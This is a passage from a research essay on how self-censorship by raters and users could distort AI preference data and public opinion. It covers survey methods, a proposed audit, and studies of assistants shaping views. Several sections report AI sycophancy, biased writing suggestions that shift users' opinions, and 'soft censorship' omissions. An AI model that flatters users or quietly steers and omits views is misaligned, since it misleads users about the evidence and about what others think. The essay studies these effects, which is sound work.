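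Silence can distort such data in two ways. People who feel outnumbered may not write a comment, so no comparison can include it. If somebody does write it, others who agree may not upvote it. Suppose 55 of a subreddit's 100 members hold a view that they wrongly think is unpopular. If all members upvote comments they agree with at the rates in Zhao and colleagues' Reddit survey (65% for views they think unpopular, 83% for popular ones) and nobody downvotes, a comment for the majority's view gets about 36 upvotes and a comment against it gets about 37. The reward model then learns to score the minority's view as the one the community prefers.

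The dataset's filters can make this worse. A comment's score is one plus its upvotes minus its downvotes, and the dataset excludes comments that score below two. A comment with 50 upvotes and 50 downvotes is therefore excluded, just like one that nobody voted on. Voters can also see the current score, and according to the documentation, a high score attracts more upvotes, so a spiral of silence could develop among voters.

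Most of the dataset is probably safe from these problems, because it covers subjects such as cooking, engineering and physics, and its creators chose communities that value helpful answers. But about 11% of the comparisons come from r/changemyview, where people debate their opinions.

### Loud minorities

Public text can also make a view look more common than it is. A model learns from documents, and one person can write many of them. If five people in a group of 100 each post 20 times about a proposal and everybody else posts once, those five write 51% of the posts. Noelle-Neumann's hard core could have this effect if its members post often. A government can do the same by having many state media outlets repeat its position. Deduplication removes exact copies but can miss rewritten versions.

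The Stanford dataset takes at most 50 comments from each Reddit post so that a few busy discussions don't dominate it, but a few prolific commenters still could. Its documentation warns that Reddit users are disproportionately male and from developed, Western, English-speaking countries, so even a balanced sample of them would not represent the public.

A developer can't correct for silence by giving more weight to every rare view. Some views are rare in the text because people are afraid to express them, and others because hardly anyone holds them. Extra weight would help the people who stay silent out of fear, but it would also exaggerate support for fringe opinions. The text alone often doesn't show why a view is rare.

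### What better prompting can recover

A better prompt can draw out views that a model has learned but seldom offers. Jiang and colleagues (2025) argued that models form an "Artificial Hivemind", citing the models' metaphors about time, which they said fall into two groups. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) instead found one dominant metaphor and many rare ones. Of 750 responses from 15 models, 80.5% compared time to a river, while a few compared it to a glacier or a candle.

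The researchers then tried different ways of asking for something less predictable on 12 topics. The most effective wordings reduced the most common idea's share of classifiable responses from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could be chance. The responses were metaphors, not opinions, and without comparable human answers, we can't tell whether the models were less varied than people.

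Another option is to ask a model for many answers at once. In a test in *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026), a single answer covered about 6% of the possible answers to simple questions, while the answers to a request for up to 100 covered more than 90%. The comparison exaggerates the problem because a single answer can't cover much of the list, but it shows that the models could produce most of the other answers when asked.

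Searching for sources can help a model present views that are too rare for it to have learned well. *DIVERGE* (2026), which combines a model with retrieved documents, roughly doubled the diversity of answers compared with asking the model repeatedly, with little loss of quality. But a longer list of views doesn't show how many people hold each one.

Prompting a model cannot recover an opinion that left no trace in its training text. Suppose that in each of two towns, 100 people write posts praising a new law and nobody posts against it. Everyone else supports the law in one town, while in the other everyone else opposes it but is afraid to say so. If both towns produce the same text, a model trained on either would give the same answers about what residents think, however a user worded the question.

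The model could still suggest objections to the law based on debates elsewhere, and some might match what the silent residents believe. But it could not identify which ones they held, and it would miss any reason that depended on local knowledge, such as a clinic that had quietly closed because of the law. A developer would have to ask the residents in a way that made it safe for them to answer.

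## Survey methods for finding hidden opinions in preference data

Survey researchers have developed several ways to make honest answers safer. Blair, Coppock and Moor (2020), in *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias*, argue that a sensitive question distorts a respondent's answer only if she has in mind someone who might judge her, thinks that person can learn her answer, thinks they prefer a particular answer, and expects to suffer if she gives a different one. A rater who pictures a reviewer reading her scores may meet all four conditions.

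Most of the methods address the second condition by making an answer hard to trace or interpret. The Bayesian truth serum instead pays people for honesty. Training requires a label for each pair of replies, so a method that only estimates how many people hold an opinion can show that the labels are wrong but can't supply better ones.

### Randomised response

Stanley Warner proposed the randomized response method in 1965. Suppose researchers want to know how many raters privately think a joke about a religion is harmless. Each rater draws a card that nobody else sees. Three-quarters of the cards read "I think this joke is harmless" and the rest read "I do not think this joke is harmless". The rater says only whether the statement on her card is true, so a "yes" could come from someone with either opinion.

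Let π be the share of raters who think the joke is harmless, p the share of cards with the first statement, and λ the share of raters who say "yes". Then

λ = pπ + (1 − p)(1 − π)

and solving for π gives Warner's estimator:

π = (λ + p − 1) / (2p − 1)

If p is 0.75 and 40% say "yes", the estimate is 0.15/0.5, or 30%. For a reviewer who knew these figures, a "yes" would still raise the probability that the rater found the joke harmless from 30% to 56%, but not to certainty.

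With 1,000 honest raters, a direct question would have a standard error of about 1.4 percentage points. The card method raises it to 3.1 points, so researchers need about 4.6 times as many people for the same precision.

### Flipping preference labels

The same idea works for comparisons between two replies. A rater makes her choice, and a random device reverses it with probability f before anyone else sees it. Computer scientists measure this protection with ε, a parameter from differential privacy. Smaller values mean more privacy. In *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025), the probability that a label is left unchanged is e^ε/(e^ε + 1). A probability of 0.75 corresponds to an ε of about 1.1, so seeing the label can change an observer's odds about the rater's choice by at most a factor of three.

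These labels can train a model if the developer corrects for the flips. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, do this by changing the loss, the quantity that training minimises:

corrected loss = [(1 − f) × L(recorded) − f × L(reversed)] / (1 − 2f)

L(recorded) is the usual loss for the recorded choice, and L(reversed) is the loss for the opposite choice. Suppose six out of ten raters prefer reply a, and the device reverses a quarter of their choices. On average, 55% of the labels then favour a, and an ordinary reward model would give it a lead of 0.20 instead of 0.41. The corrected loss restores the lead to 0.41 on average.

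This correction is unsuitable for labels that raters have already falsified, because it assumes random errors, while social pressure causes errors in one direction. In the earlier example of falsification, the expressed share for a was 30%. Correcting for an assumed flip rate of 25% would lower the estimate to 10%, further from the true 60%.

Who sees the original choice also matters. *Differentially Private Reward Estimation with Preference Feedback* (Chowdhury, Zhou and Natarajan, 2023) distinguishes local privacy, where the device alters each label before the developer receives it, from central privacy, where the developer holds the true labels and protects them during training. Central privacy reduces accuracy less in large datasets, but it would not reassure a rater who fears her own employer. *Private Direct Preference Optimization for LLM Alignment* (Jiang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026)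 describes a privacy method used to train models with up to 32 billion parameters. The method limits what an outsider could infer about a rater's choice from the finished model, but it does not hide the choice from the company that collects it.

Even local privacy weakens when one person rates many similar items. If a rater finds none of 100 jokes offensive and the device flips a quarter of her labels, about 25 jokes will be recorded as offensive. For a rater who finds them all offensive, the number will be about 75, so a reviewer can easily tell the two raters apart. Under the standard rule that privacy losses add up, the device would have to flip about 49.7% of the labels to protect all 100 together as well as it now protects one. *Towards User-level Private Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (2025) likewise finds that randomised response becomes much less useful when each person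 supplies many labels.

### List experiments

The list experiments in Saudi Arabia and Russia concealed each person's opinion by asking only how many statements they agreed with. Suppose researchers randomly divide 2,000 raters into two equal groups. One group sees four ordinary statements, such as "I prefer short replies to long ones", and each rater reports how many they agree with. The other group sees the same four plus "I think this joke is harmless". If the averages are 1.90 and 2.25, the extra statement has added 0.35 to the average count, so an estimated 35% of raters think the joke is harmless. If only 20% say so when asked directly, about 15% of all raters seem to be hiding that opinion.

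A list experiment gives only a figure for the whole group, so it can be used to audit preference data but not to label it. A rater who reports agreeing with three statements may or may not have included the one about the joke. Her count does reveal her opinion if she agrees with all five or none, so researchers try to mix statements that most people accept with statements that most reject. They also have to assume that people count honestly and that the extra statement doesn't change their view of the others.

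Blair and colleagues calculate that in a typical study of 2,000 people, the standard error is 4.1 points for a list experiment and 1.1 for a direct question. The list experiment would need about 28,000 people to be as precise as the direct question. According to the paper's later *Errata*, the list experiment is more accurate only if direct answers are off by more than 5.6 points in a sample of 1,000, or 3.9 points in a sample of 2,000. Giving everyone two lists, with the sensitive statement in only one of them, roughly halves the variance of the list experiment's estimate.

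### How accurate these methods are

The best test of a survey method compares its answers with a known result. In *An Empirical Validation Study of Popular Survey Methodologies for Sensitive Questions*, Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) checked four kinds of question against the official vote in Mississippi's 2011 referendum on an anti-abortion measure.

| Method | Error in the estimated vote for the measure |
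|---|---|
| Direct question | 24.9 points |
| List experiment | 18.0 points |
| Endorsement experiment | 2.8 points |
| Randomised response | 1.5 points |

In the endorsement experiment, researchers asked respondents about a politician and told only some of them that he supported the measure. They could then infer attitudes towards the measure from the difference between the groups' answers. The randomised response question was simpler than Warner's. People tossed a coin and said "yes" if it landed heads or if they had voted for the measure.

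Randomised response did much worse in an online study. Höglinger and Jann (2018), in *More is not always better*, had 6,505 people on Mechanical Turk play dice games and compared their reports of cheating with what they had done. Two versions of the method did not reduce misreporting compared with direct questions. This result may be the better guide for AI developers, because many raters are also online workers who follow written instructions without help.

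The method is fragile because it depends on people following the rules. In the card example, 30% of raters find the joke harmless. If a fifth of them say "no" whatever their card says, Warner's formula gives an estimate of 21%, which is lower than the 24% a direct question would give if the same people lied. If instead one in five of all raters carelessly answers at random, the estimate rises to 34%, and researchers who expected people to hide this opinion could mistake the increase for greater honesty.

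The crosswise model, a newer version of the randomized response technique, pairs a sensitive statement with a harmless one, such as having been born in November or December, and asks whether exactly one of the two is true. Researchers disagree about how much of its success is due to random answers. *False Positives and the “More-is-Better” Assumption in Sensitive Question Research* (2021) attributes biased estimates partly to people who rush through the questionnaire, and finds the problem less severe for list experiments. Meisters, Hoffmann and Musch (2022), in *More than random responding*, argue that random answers don't explain the model's results.

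Meta-analyses suggest that people usually hide less than researchers expect. Blair and colleagues compared 264 list experiments with direct questions and found differences typically below ten points. On average, people overstated their support for authoritarian regimes by about 14 points and understated vote buying by about 8, but showed almost no sign of hiding prejudice. *A Meta-analysis of the Relative Effectiveness of the Item Count Technique* (Li and Van den Noortgate, 2022) pooled 246 results and found that people were 8.9 points more likely to select a sensitive item in a list experiment than when asked directly.

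The findings on prejudice are probably the most relevant to raters who judge offensive jokes, and they suggest that an audit might find little. But the averages in those findings may be too low, because a list experiment can miss most of what people hide. In Mississippi, it removed only about 7 of the 25 points of error.

### The Bayesian truth serum

Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004) asks each person for her own answer and for a prediction of how everyone else will answer. An answer earns points if it is "surprisingly common", meaning more common than people predicted. Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning*, give the score for an answer as

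ln(actual share / average predicted share)

where the average is a geometric mean. A second score penalises inaccurate predictions.

Suppose 40% of raters call a joke harmless and 60% call it offensive, but on average they predicted 25% and 75%. "Harmless" scores ln(0.40/0.25), or 0.47, and "offensive" scores ln(0.60/0.75), or −0.22. The minority answer scores higher because it was more common than raters predicted.

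Raters don't know these figures when they answer, but they still have a reason to be honest. A rater who thinks the joke is harmless treats her own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so she predicts more "harmless" answers than raters who disagree with her do. She therefore expects the average prediction for "harmless" to be too low, and expects to gain by giving that answer. A rater who finds the joke offensive can reason the same way.

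This argument assumes a large group whose members start from the same beliefs, learn something about others from their own opinions, and try to maximise their points. It also assumes that everyone else answers honestly. If only 20% dare to say "harmless" and the average prediction is still 25%, answering "harmless" scores −0.22 and answering "offensive" scores 0.06, so someone whose real opinion is "harmless" scores higher by hiding it.

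The output includes a label for each item, which a developer can use for training. Unlike the Peer Truth Serum, the method doesn't need a record of past answers, so it can handle a choice between two new replies, as long as raters also predict how others will choose. Neither method hides answers from a reviewer.

### Private answers and guesses about others

When people fill in a questionnaire alone, they have no interviewer to impress. Blair and colleagues could not measure how much this helps, because researchers tended to use different formats for different topics. Raters already work alone at a screen, so the people they might want to impress are those who read their answers later. To give raters privacy, a developer would have to let an outside organisation collect the answers and remove the worker IDs. The developer could still train a model on the labels, but would find it harder to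 identify careless raters.

Researchers can also ask a rater what most of her colleagues think, which lets her describe an unpopular opinion without admitting that she holds it. Comparing these guesses with anonymous answers can reveal pluralistic ignorance, as it did among the married men in Riyadh. But people tend to assume that others share their opinions (the looking-glass effect), so a rater's guess partly reflects her own view. The guess is therefore useful for an audit but a poor substitute for her own label.

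Randomly assigning raters to private or visible conditions, as the Berkeley experiment did with voters, avoids most of these complications because raters don't have to draw cards, count statements or make predictions. The difference between the groups shows how visibility changes the answers, and developers can also train a model on the private group's labels. The method cannot identify which raters in the visible group changed their answers, and it misses opinions that people hide even when promised privacy.

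### Little use on human preference data so far

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have used these methods to test whether human raters hide their preferences. *Privacy-Preserving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Decoupled Reward Modeling* (2026) lists several 2025 papers that apply randomised response to preference labels, but that research aims to keep labels from leaking. Researchers who randomly flip labels after people have given them cannot learn whether those people would have answered differently with more privacy.

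In *Hidden Topics*, Chupilkin (2026) ran list experiments on three AI models: Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-5. Sonnet never said "yes" when asked directly whether torture, discrimination, mass surveillance or a first nuclear strike can sometimes be justified, but its counts rose when a statement that any one of them can be was added to the list. Adding "The Sun rises in the West" had no effect, so the models were not giving higher counts just because the lists were longer. They may still have counted a debatable statement less reliably than an obviously false one.

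Replacing human raters with AI may not remove the problem. *Two Wrongs, No Right* (2026), an audit of three models that label text for social scientists, describes some errors as leniency and others as overcorrection or excessive neutrality. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) uses factorial surveys, which ask respondents to judge invented cases with randomly varied details rather than give their opinions of social groups directly. It finds that social desirability effects are particularly strong in models trained to follow instructions.

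Mytsyk and colleagues used the Bayesian truth serum as a training reward, with a model's own repeated answers in place of human respondents. After training, the model changed its answer under pressure from a user 4% of the time, down from 23%. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, also rewarded models for answers that helped predict other models' answers.

Park, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*, propose charges that make honesty the best strategy for human raters who want to pull the model towards their own opinions. The proposal is theoretical and does not cover raters who give up their opinions because they fear disapproval.

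### An audit that could fail

Random assignment is the most practical basis for an audit. A list experiment with 2,000 people often fails to detect even a ten-point difference between hidden and stated opinion. The experiment suggested earlier for paid raters already compares private with reviewed work. To separate falsification from noise, it also needs repeated ratings and a clear threshold for failure. It could run as follows:

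1. A separate group of raters looks at pairs of replies on contested subjects and guesses which reply most raters would choose. The researchers keep 20 pairs where at least 70% guess the same reply, called the expected reply here. They add 20 pairs with answers they can check.
2. They randomly divide 800 other raters into two equal groups and pay everyone the same flat fee. Private raters send their answers to a university under a code word they make up. Visible raters work under their own names, and a reviewer comments on their work.
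3. Everyone may skip a pair, and the researchers count the skips.
4. A week later, everyone rates the same pairs again under the same conditions.

The audit should be able to detect a five-point shift, which would halve the reward model's lead for a reply that 60% of raters prefer. To have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about 1,570 independent answers. Answers from the same rater tend to be similar, so they provide less information than independent ones. If the correlation between them is 0.2, 20 answers from one rater count as about four independent answers, and each group needs about 380 raters. The 0.2 is a guess that a pilot study could check.

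The table shows how the visible group should differ from the private group under each explanation.

| Explanation | Share choosing the expected reply | Agreement between first and second ratings | Accuracy on checkable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible raters falsify their answers | Higher | Similar or higher | Similar |
| Visible raters are more careless | Closer to 50% | Lower | Lower |
| Visible raters are more careful | Further from 50% | Higher | Higher |
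| Visible raters censor themselves | Higher among those who answer, with more skips | Similar | Similar |

Greater care could look like falsification if most raters sincerely prefer the expected reply, but its effect should be small. Suppose 60% prefer that reply and a tenth of the private group's answers are random. The private group would then choose it 59% of the time. Eliminating the random answers would raise this only to 60%, so greater care could not by itself explain a rise to 65%.

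A difference of one point or less would count against the hypothesis. With 400 raters in each group and a correlation of 0.2, the margin of error is about 3.4 points, so a difference this small would rule out a five-point shift towards the expected reply. The researchers would also have to ask the private raters whether they believed nobody could trace their answers. If many doubted this, both groups may have been hiding the same opinions.

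If the audit finds falsification, the developer can train on the private group's labels, provided it has decided that private preferences should count. It could also collect new ratings on the affected subjects privately and use reviewers only for questions with checkable answers.

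## AI assistants as a guide to what other people think

Noelle-Neumann thought that people learn mostly from the mass media which opinions are common and safe to state. They may now learn some of this from AI assistants. Suppose a woman opposes a plan to legalise assisted dying and discusses it with a chatbot. The conversation might persuade her to support the plan. It might instead leave her opinion unchanged but make her think hardly anyone shares it. Or it might change how willing she is to say what she thinks.

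If a chatbot only persuades a user to change her opinion, she can speak as freely as before, now arguing for the other side. A spiral of silence requires a change in what she thinks others believe or in her willingness to speak, but most experiments on AI and opinion have measured persuasion.

An assistant could affect the climate of opinion that people perceive in four ways:

- It could complete or rewrite what people post, which changes the opinions that others read.
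- It could give a one-sided answer that users take for the general view.
- It could refuse a request or add a warning, which users take as a sign that the subject is taboo.
- It could estimate how many people hold an opinion.

### Writing suggestions

For *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to reply to an online post about whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The rest saw suggestions from GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which the researchers had secretly prompted to argue either for or against social media. People who used the favourable model were about twice as likely as unaided writers to argue that social media is good, and the critical model had a similar effect in the other direction. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable model said social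 media was good for society, compared with 35% of unaided writers.

Convenience accounted for part of the effect on the posts, because participants who wrote quickly moved furthest towards the model's side. But those who spent four to six minutes writing also moved towards it, and participants took only 11.5% of their sentences entirely from the model. Few noticed the bias, and even when the model contradicted their own view, only 30% thought its suggestions were unbalanced.

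*Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) was a larger follow-up on more divisive subjects. In its two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people, both participants' writing and their attitudes again moved towards the AI's position. The topics included the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, which reported on the work when it appeared in a journal in March 2026. Particle.news' *Biased AI Autocomplete Can Shift Opinions, Peer-Reviewed Study Finds* reports that attitudes shifted by about half a point on a five-point scale and that warning people about the bias did little to reduce the shift.

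Neither team reported what participants thought other people believed. Their findings still matter for a spiral of silence because other people read what participants write. In Jakesch and colleagues' experiment, the effect on posts (about 0.5 standard deviations) was more than twice the effect on attitudes (about 0.2). The comparison is rough because the scales differ, but it suggests that participants' opinions had moved less than their posts implied. A reader would then get a false impression of public opinion even though nobody had been afraid to speak.

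Both teams deliberately used biased assistants. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) tested ordinary models in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*. They had nine models draft or improve social media posts on 13 contested topics, with instructions to preserve the original voice and meaning. The models still shifted the opinions expressed, mostly in the same direction as one another. For example, one of Google's Gemma models made posts on feminism more favourable to it, whichever side the author had taken, and made posts on atheism less favourable. The main analysis excluded edits that reversed the author's stance, so the shifts were in how strongly each post expressed that stance.

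Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled what happens when people read one another's edited posts. Opinions run from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), and each person repeatedly updates hers:

new opinion = λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average opinion in other people's edited posts

Here λ measures how stubborn a person is. In the simplest version, the AI moves every post part of the way towards a fixed point, which has the same effect as adding a neighbour whom everybody listens to and who never changes her mind. If everyone starts at 0.50 with a λ of 0.2, and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 0.80, a single edit changes a post from 0.50 to 0.53, but opinions eventually settle at about 0.59.

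Everyone in this model always posts, so the amplification comes from persuasion, not silence. Real people who see the edited posts and feel outnumbered might also stop posting, which would shift the visible balance of opinion further.

AI suggestions can also narrow what people write about. *Reactive Writers* (2026) compares them to news coverage, which influences which issues the public considers important. Its participants tended to organise their thoughts around the angle the AI had suggested, though the study is not strictly causal. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) cites earlier findings that writing with AI can make essays more alike and push Indian authors towards Western ways of describing their own festivals and food.

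### One-sided answers

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, showed 2,004 people imitation search results on four debated health topics. Some people saw an AI summary that stressed benefits, others saw one that stressed harms, and a control group saw none. Attitudes moved towards the summary by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Support for related policies moved significantly only when the summary stressed harms. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), participants switched to the AI's side in 21% of cases.

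Both results concern people's own views. A participant who changed her mind about a health risk may have thought the summary reflected what most people believe, or she may have found the evidence convincing. The researchers could have separated these explanations by asking what share of the public she thought agreed.

Users are probably less likely to take an answer as what most people think if they believe the assistant is partisan. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people were harder to persuade when they thought the model was politically biased. A user who suspects bias might take a one-sided answer as evidence of what the company believes and not change her idea of public opinion.

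An assistant can also comment on other people's posts. Tsirtsis and colleagues tested the instructions behind "Explain this post", a feature on the social network X that uses the chatbot Grok to add context. On abortion, Grok's context supported the post more often when the post was pro-life than when it was pro-choice. They traced the difference to a single guideline from X. Readers who see one side's posts supported and the other's questioned may conclude that one view is more respectable, but the audit didn't test this because it included no readers.

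Researchers have measured beliefs about other people more directly in economic games. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, participants played with AI agents or with humans and could earn a bonus by correctly guessing how often other participants cooperated. Those who had played with fair-minded agents gave the highest estimates, higher even than those who had played with humans. *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026) found that people's beliefs about what others would and should contribute were about the same in groups labelled human and groups labelled AI.

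Contact with an AI can change what people expect of one another, at least in games. It is uncertain whether this extends to opinions. The AI in these games is one of the players whose behaviour participants are trying to predict. A chatbot that discusses assisted dying is not a member of the public, so a user has less reason to treat its answer as a sample of public opinion.

### Refusals and warnings

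A user whose chatbot refuses to discuss something might conclude that decent people do not discuss it. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies refusals, cites an article by Michele Zappavigna that describes them as "moral regulation". But refusals have become rare on some sensitive subjects. In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books* (2026), six models refused only 0.07% of requests about restricted books and comparable unrestricted ones. Instead, they answered and added warnings about the content.

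A model can also leave something out without saying so, which *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) calls "soft censorship". A user who doesn't notice the omission can't take it as a sign of a taboo, but it may still make a view seem rarer. According to *AI chatbots might spread gov’t curbs on online speech*, models answering a user in Australia were much more likely to write criticism of the authorities in countries such as Japan and the United States than in countries such as China and Saudi Arabia, where the law restricts such criticism. A user in Australia can legally publish criticism of any of these governments.

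Whether an assistant's refusals contribute to a spiral of silence depends on whom users hold responsible for them. A user who thinks the company is protecting itself from lawsuits learns nothing from a refusal about what other people think. User studies have mostly asked about other things. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) measured reactions such as satisfaction, frustration and perceived helpfulness. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) notes that users generally prefer refusals that come with an explanation. Users could infer more about public opinion from an explanation like "many people find this offensive" than from "our policy doesn't allow this", which is only about the company.

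### Estimates of public opinion

A user can also ask an AI assistant what most people think. In *Characterizing the ability of LLMs to recapitulate Americans' distributional responses*, Gong, Sanders and Schneier (2026) compared two ways of getting an answer from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. They used 84 questions from a survey of about 60,000 Americans and divided the population into 20 groups by race, gender and ideology. In one method, they had the model answer each question 20 times as a member of a group. In the other, they asked it directly what percentage of the group would choose each answer.

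The role-playing model often gave the same answer all 20 times, so minority opinions disappeared. When the researchers asked for percentages instead, the model slightly exaggerated how much people disagreed, but its estimates were closer to the survey results than the role-played answers were in 77% of the 1,680 combinations of question and group. *ChatGPT is not A Man but Das Man* (2025) also found that simulated respondents overstate the main opinion within a group and can erase minority views. These errors are a serious problem for researchers who replace survey respondents with AI, but they don't show that a chatbot would tell a user that hardly anyone shares her view.

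An estimate can have a realistic spread and still be wrong about which side is ahead. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared several models' estimates with polls from the 2024 American presidential election. Polls showed voters about equally divided on Kamala Harris, but many models estimated that 60 to 80% or more viewed her favourably. Their errors on Donald Trump were smaller, and whether the estimates were too high or too low depended on the poll. A Harris critic who trusted the models' estimates of her support would have wrongly felt badly outnumbered.

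To tell whether people are silent because they misjudge what others think, a model would also have to know what they believe others think. An international survey found that 69% of people would give 1% of their income to fight climate change, but that people thought only 43% would. Powdthavee and Geiger (2026), in *Can large language models predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, asked four models to estimate this perceived level of support in 125 countries. When the models weren't given the actual level of support in each country, their estimates had almost no correlation with the survey results. Given that figure and other national statistics, the most accurate model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, was off by 5.1 percentage points on average, compared with 5.4 for guessing the same number for every country.

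The models in these tests are well behind the best ones of late 2026. An assistant that can search the web also may not need to guess what people think if it can find a published poll. But nobody polls most workplaces, families or groups of friends, whose opinions may matter more than the country's.

Without a poll, an assistant has to rely on what people have said, which may not be what they think. *Everyone Conforms, No One Believes* (2026) reports a simulation in which 80% of the AI agents in a group privately opposed a policy. After a discussion in which many of them conformed, the researchers privately asked the dissenting agents what share of the others opposed it. GPT-4o-mini's average estimate was 66%, and GPT-4o's was 49%. The paper also gives an average of 42% for a third model, Kimi-K2.7, but reports that almost none of its estimates were below 50%, so one of these figures must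 be wrong. Like people in a spiral of silence, the agents mistook the share who expressed opposition for the share who were actually opposed.

AI summaries can underrepresent minority views even when people have expressed them. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers collected 1,000 opinions from Americans on each of two questions and asked each person whether most of the country would disagree with them. Every model's summaries represented people who thought they were in the minority less well than everyone else. Anyone who relied on such a summary could therefore miss the views of the people least likely to speak up.

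Accurate estimates could have the opposite effect. An assistant that reported a reliable poll could correct the kind of mistake that the married men in Riyadh made about their neighbours.

### Where sycophancy comes from

Noelle-Neumann's television viewers all saw the same programmes, but an assistant can adapt its answer to each user. A sycophantic assistant will tend to agree with a dissenter, which might encourage her to speak.

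Some researchers have traced sycophancy to the human ratings used in training. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of raters' choices between replies. They had GPT-4 compare each pair of replies on 23 features, such as truthfulness and politeness. A reply's match with the user's views was among the best predictors of whether the rater chose it.

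A feature can be among the best predictors and still have a weak effect. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to judge how strongly each reply in HH-RLHF and two other datasets agreed with the user. The table shows the percentage of pairs in which the preferred reply agreed more with the user, minus the percentage in which it agreed less.

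| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Contested moral or interpersonal claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid raters acting as the user | +10.6 | +14.7 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users of a public website | +8.6 | +19.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Raters in five countries | +1.5 | +3.3 | −2.3 |

The general preference for agreement was weak. In HH-RLHF, the preferred reply was more agreeable in 35.5% of comparisons, less agreeable in 24.9%, and equally agreeable in the rest. The preference was often strongest where agreement was reasonable, such as when the user was right. The researchers think the differences between datasets partly reflect how each project chose and instructed its raters.

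The column for contested moral or interpersonal claims is the most relevant to a spiral of silence, because Noelle-Neumann expected spirals on divisive moral issues. In all three datasets, raters favoured agreement more on these claims than overall. A model trained on such choices could therefore learn to agree with users on the subjects where they feel most exposed.

Inappropriate agreement may also come from sources other than human ratings. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model with an AI judge, and inappropriate agreement was about three percentage points higher when the judge's grading criteria stressed values such as empathy and social harmony than when they played these values down. The researchers had picked values likely to have this effect, and randomly chosen ones had mixed results. Personalisation had a larger effect, with inappropriate agreement rising by seven percentage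 points across 14 models when a profile of the user appeared just before her question.

### Whether an agreeable assistant emboldens dissenters

*Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing this. In the study, 83 people talked with a chatbot about whether economic growth helps the environment. The chatbot always agreed with them, always disagreed, or gave both sides. Each participant then discussed the same question with a person whom the researchers had told to keep disagreeing at first and then move gradually towards a consensus.

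People who had talked to the agreeable chatbot expressed agreement with their human opponent more often, in 49% of their turns, compared with 39% after the balanced chatbot and 31% after the opposing one. They did not argue back more, expressing disagreement in 12% of turns, compared with 11% and 14%. They seem to have picked up the chatbot's agreeable manner instead of gaining the confidence to dissent.

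This is weak evidence against emboldening. Each group had fewer than 30 people, the topic carries little stigma, and nobody was told that they were outnumbered. Participants also had to take part in the discussion, so the experiment could not show whether the chatbot would have encouraged a silent person to speak.

If assistants convinced all users that most people agreed with them, the public record could become more accurate. At the posting rates in the Reddit survey, a view held by 40% of people makes up about 27% of posts if everyone knows which side is larger, but 40%, its true share, if both sides think they are the majority. This assumes that feeling outnumbered causes the difference in posting.

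A chatbot's praise for a user's argument does not show her how many people agree with it. The chatbot can also agree with her only if it has some indication of her opinion. A user who hides her view, perhaps by asking for a neutral summary, will get the standard answer. The most fearful dissenters may therefore get the least encouragement, unless a stored profile reveals their views.

### The missing experiment

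An assistant can contribute to a spiral of silence only if its output changes what users think others believe, and that change then affects whether they speak. The second step has some support. Zhao and colleagues and many earlier researchers found that people who feel outnumbered speak less, though most of this evidence is correlational. The Riyadh experiment showed that correcting a belief about others can change behaviour, but the behaviour was signing wives up for a job service rather than speaking out.

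None of the experiments on one-sided answers, refusals or writing suggestions described here tested the first step for opinions. Researchers could do so without much difficulty. They could randomly assign people to discuss a contested issue with an assistant that is one-sided, balanced or agrees with them, then pay them for accurate guesses about what share of the public holds each view. To measure willingness to speak through a real decision, they could then ask participants for permission to publish their opinions under their real names.

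Detecting an effect on speech would take far more people than detecting an effect on perceived opinion. If guesses about public opinion have a standard deviation of 20 points, about 250 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a five-point shift. But if willingness to speak changes by a third of a point for each point of perceived support, as in the earlier example based on the average correlation, that shift would change the share who speak by less than two points. Detecting this change would take about 14,000 people per group. An experiment with a few hundred people could show whether assistants change the perceived climate of opinion, but finding no effect on speech would be very weak evidence that there is none.

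## Retraining on feedback the model has influenced

An AI assistant that makes a view look rare could affect more than its current users. If some of them stop expressing the view, and the developer trains the next model on what they write and rate, the next assistant may make the view look rarer still. This loop has four links:

1. The model shows users a certain share of dissent, for example in an estimate of public opinion or in the range of views it offers.
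2. People who dissent adjust what they express to that share.
3. The developer collects what people express.
4. The developer fits the next model to this record.

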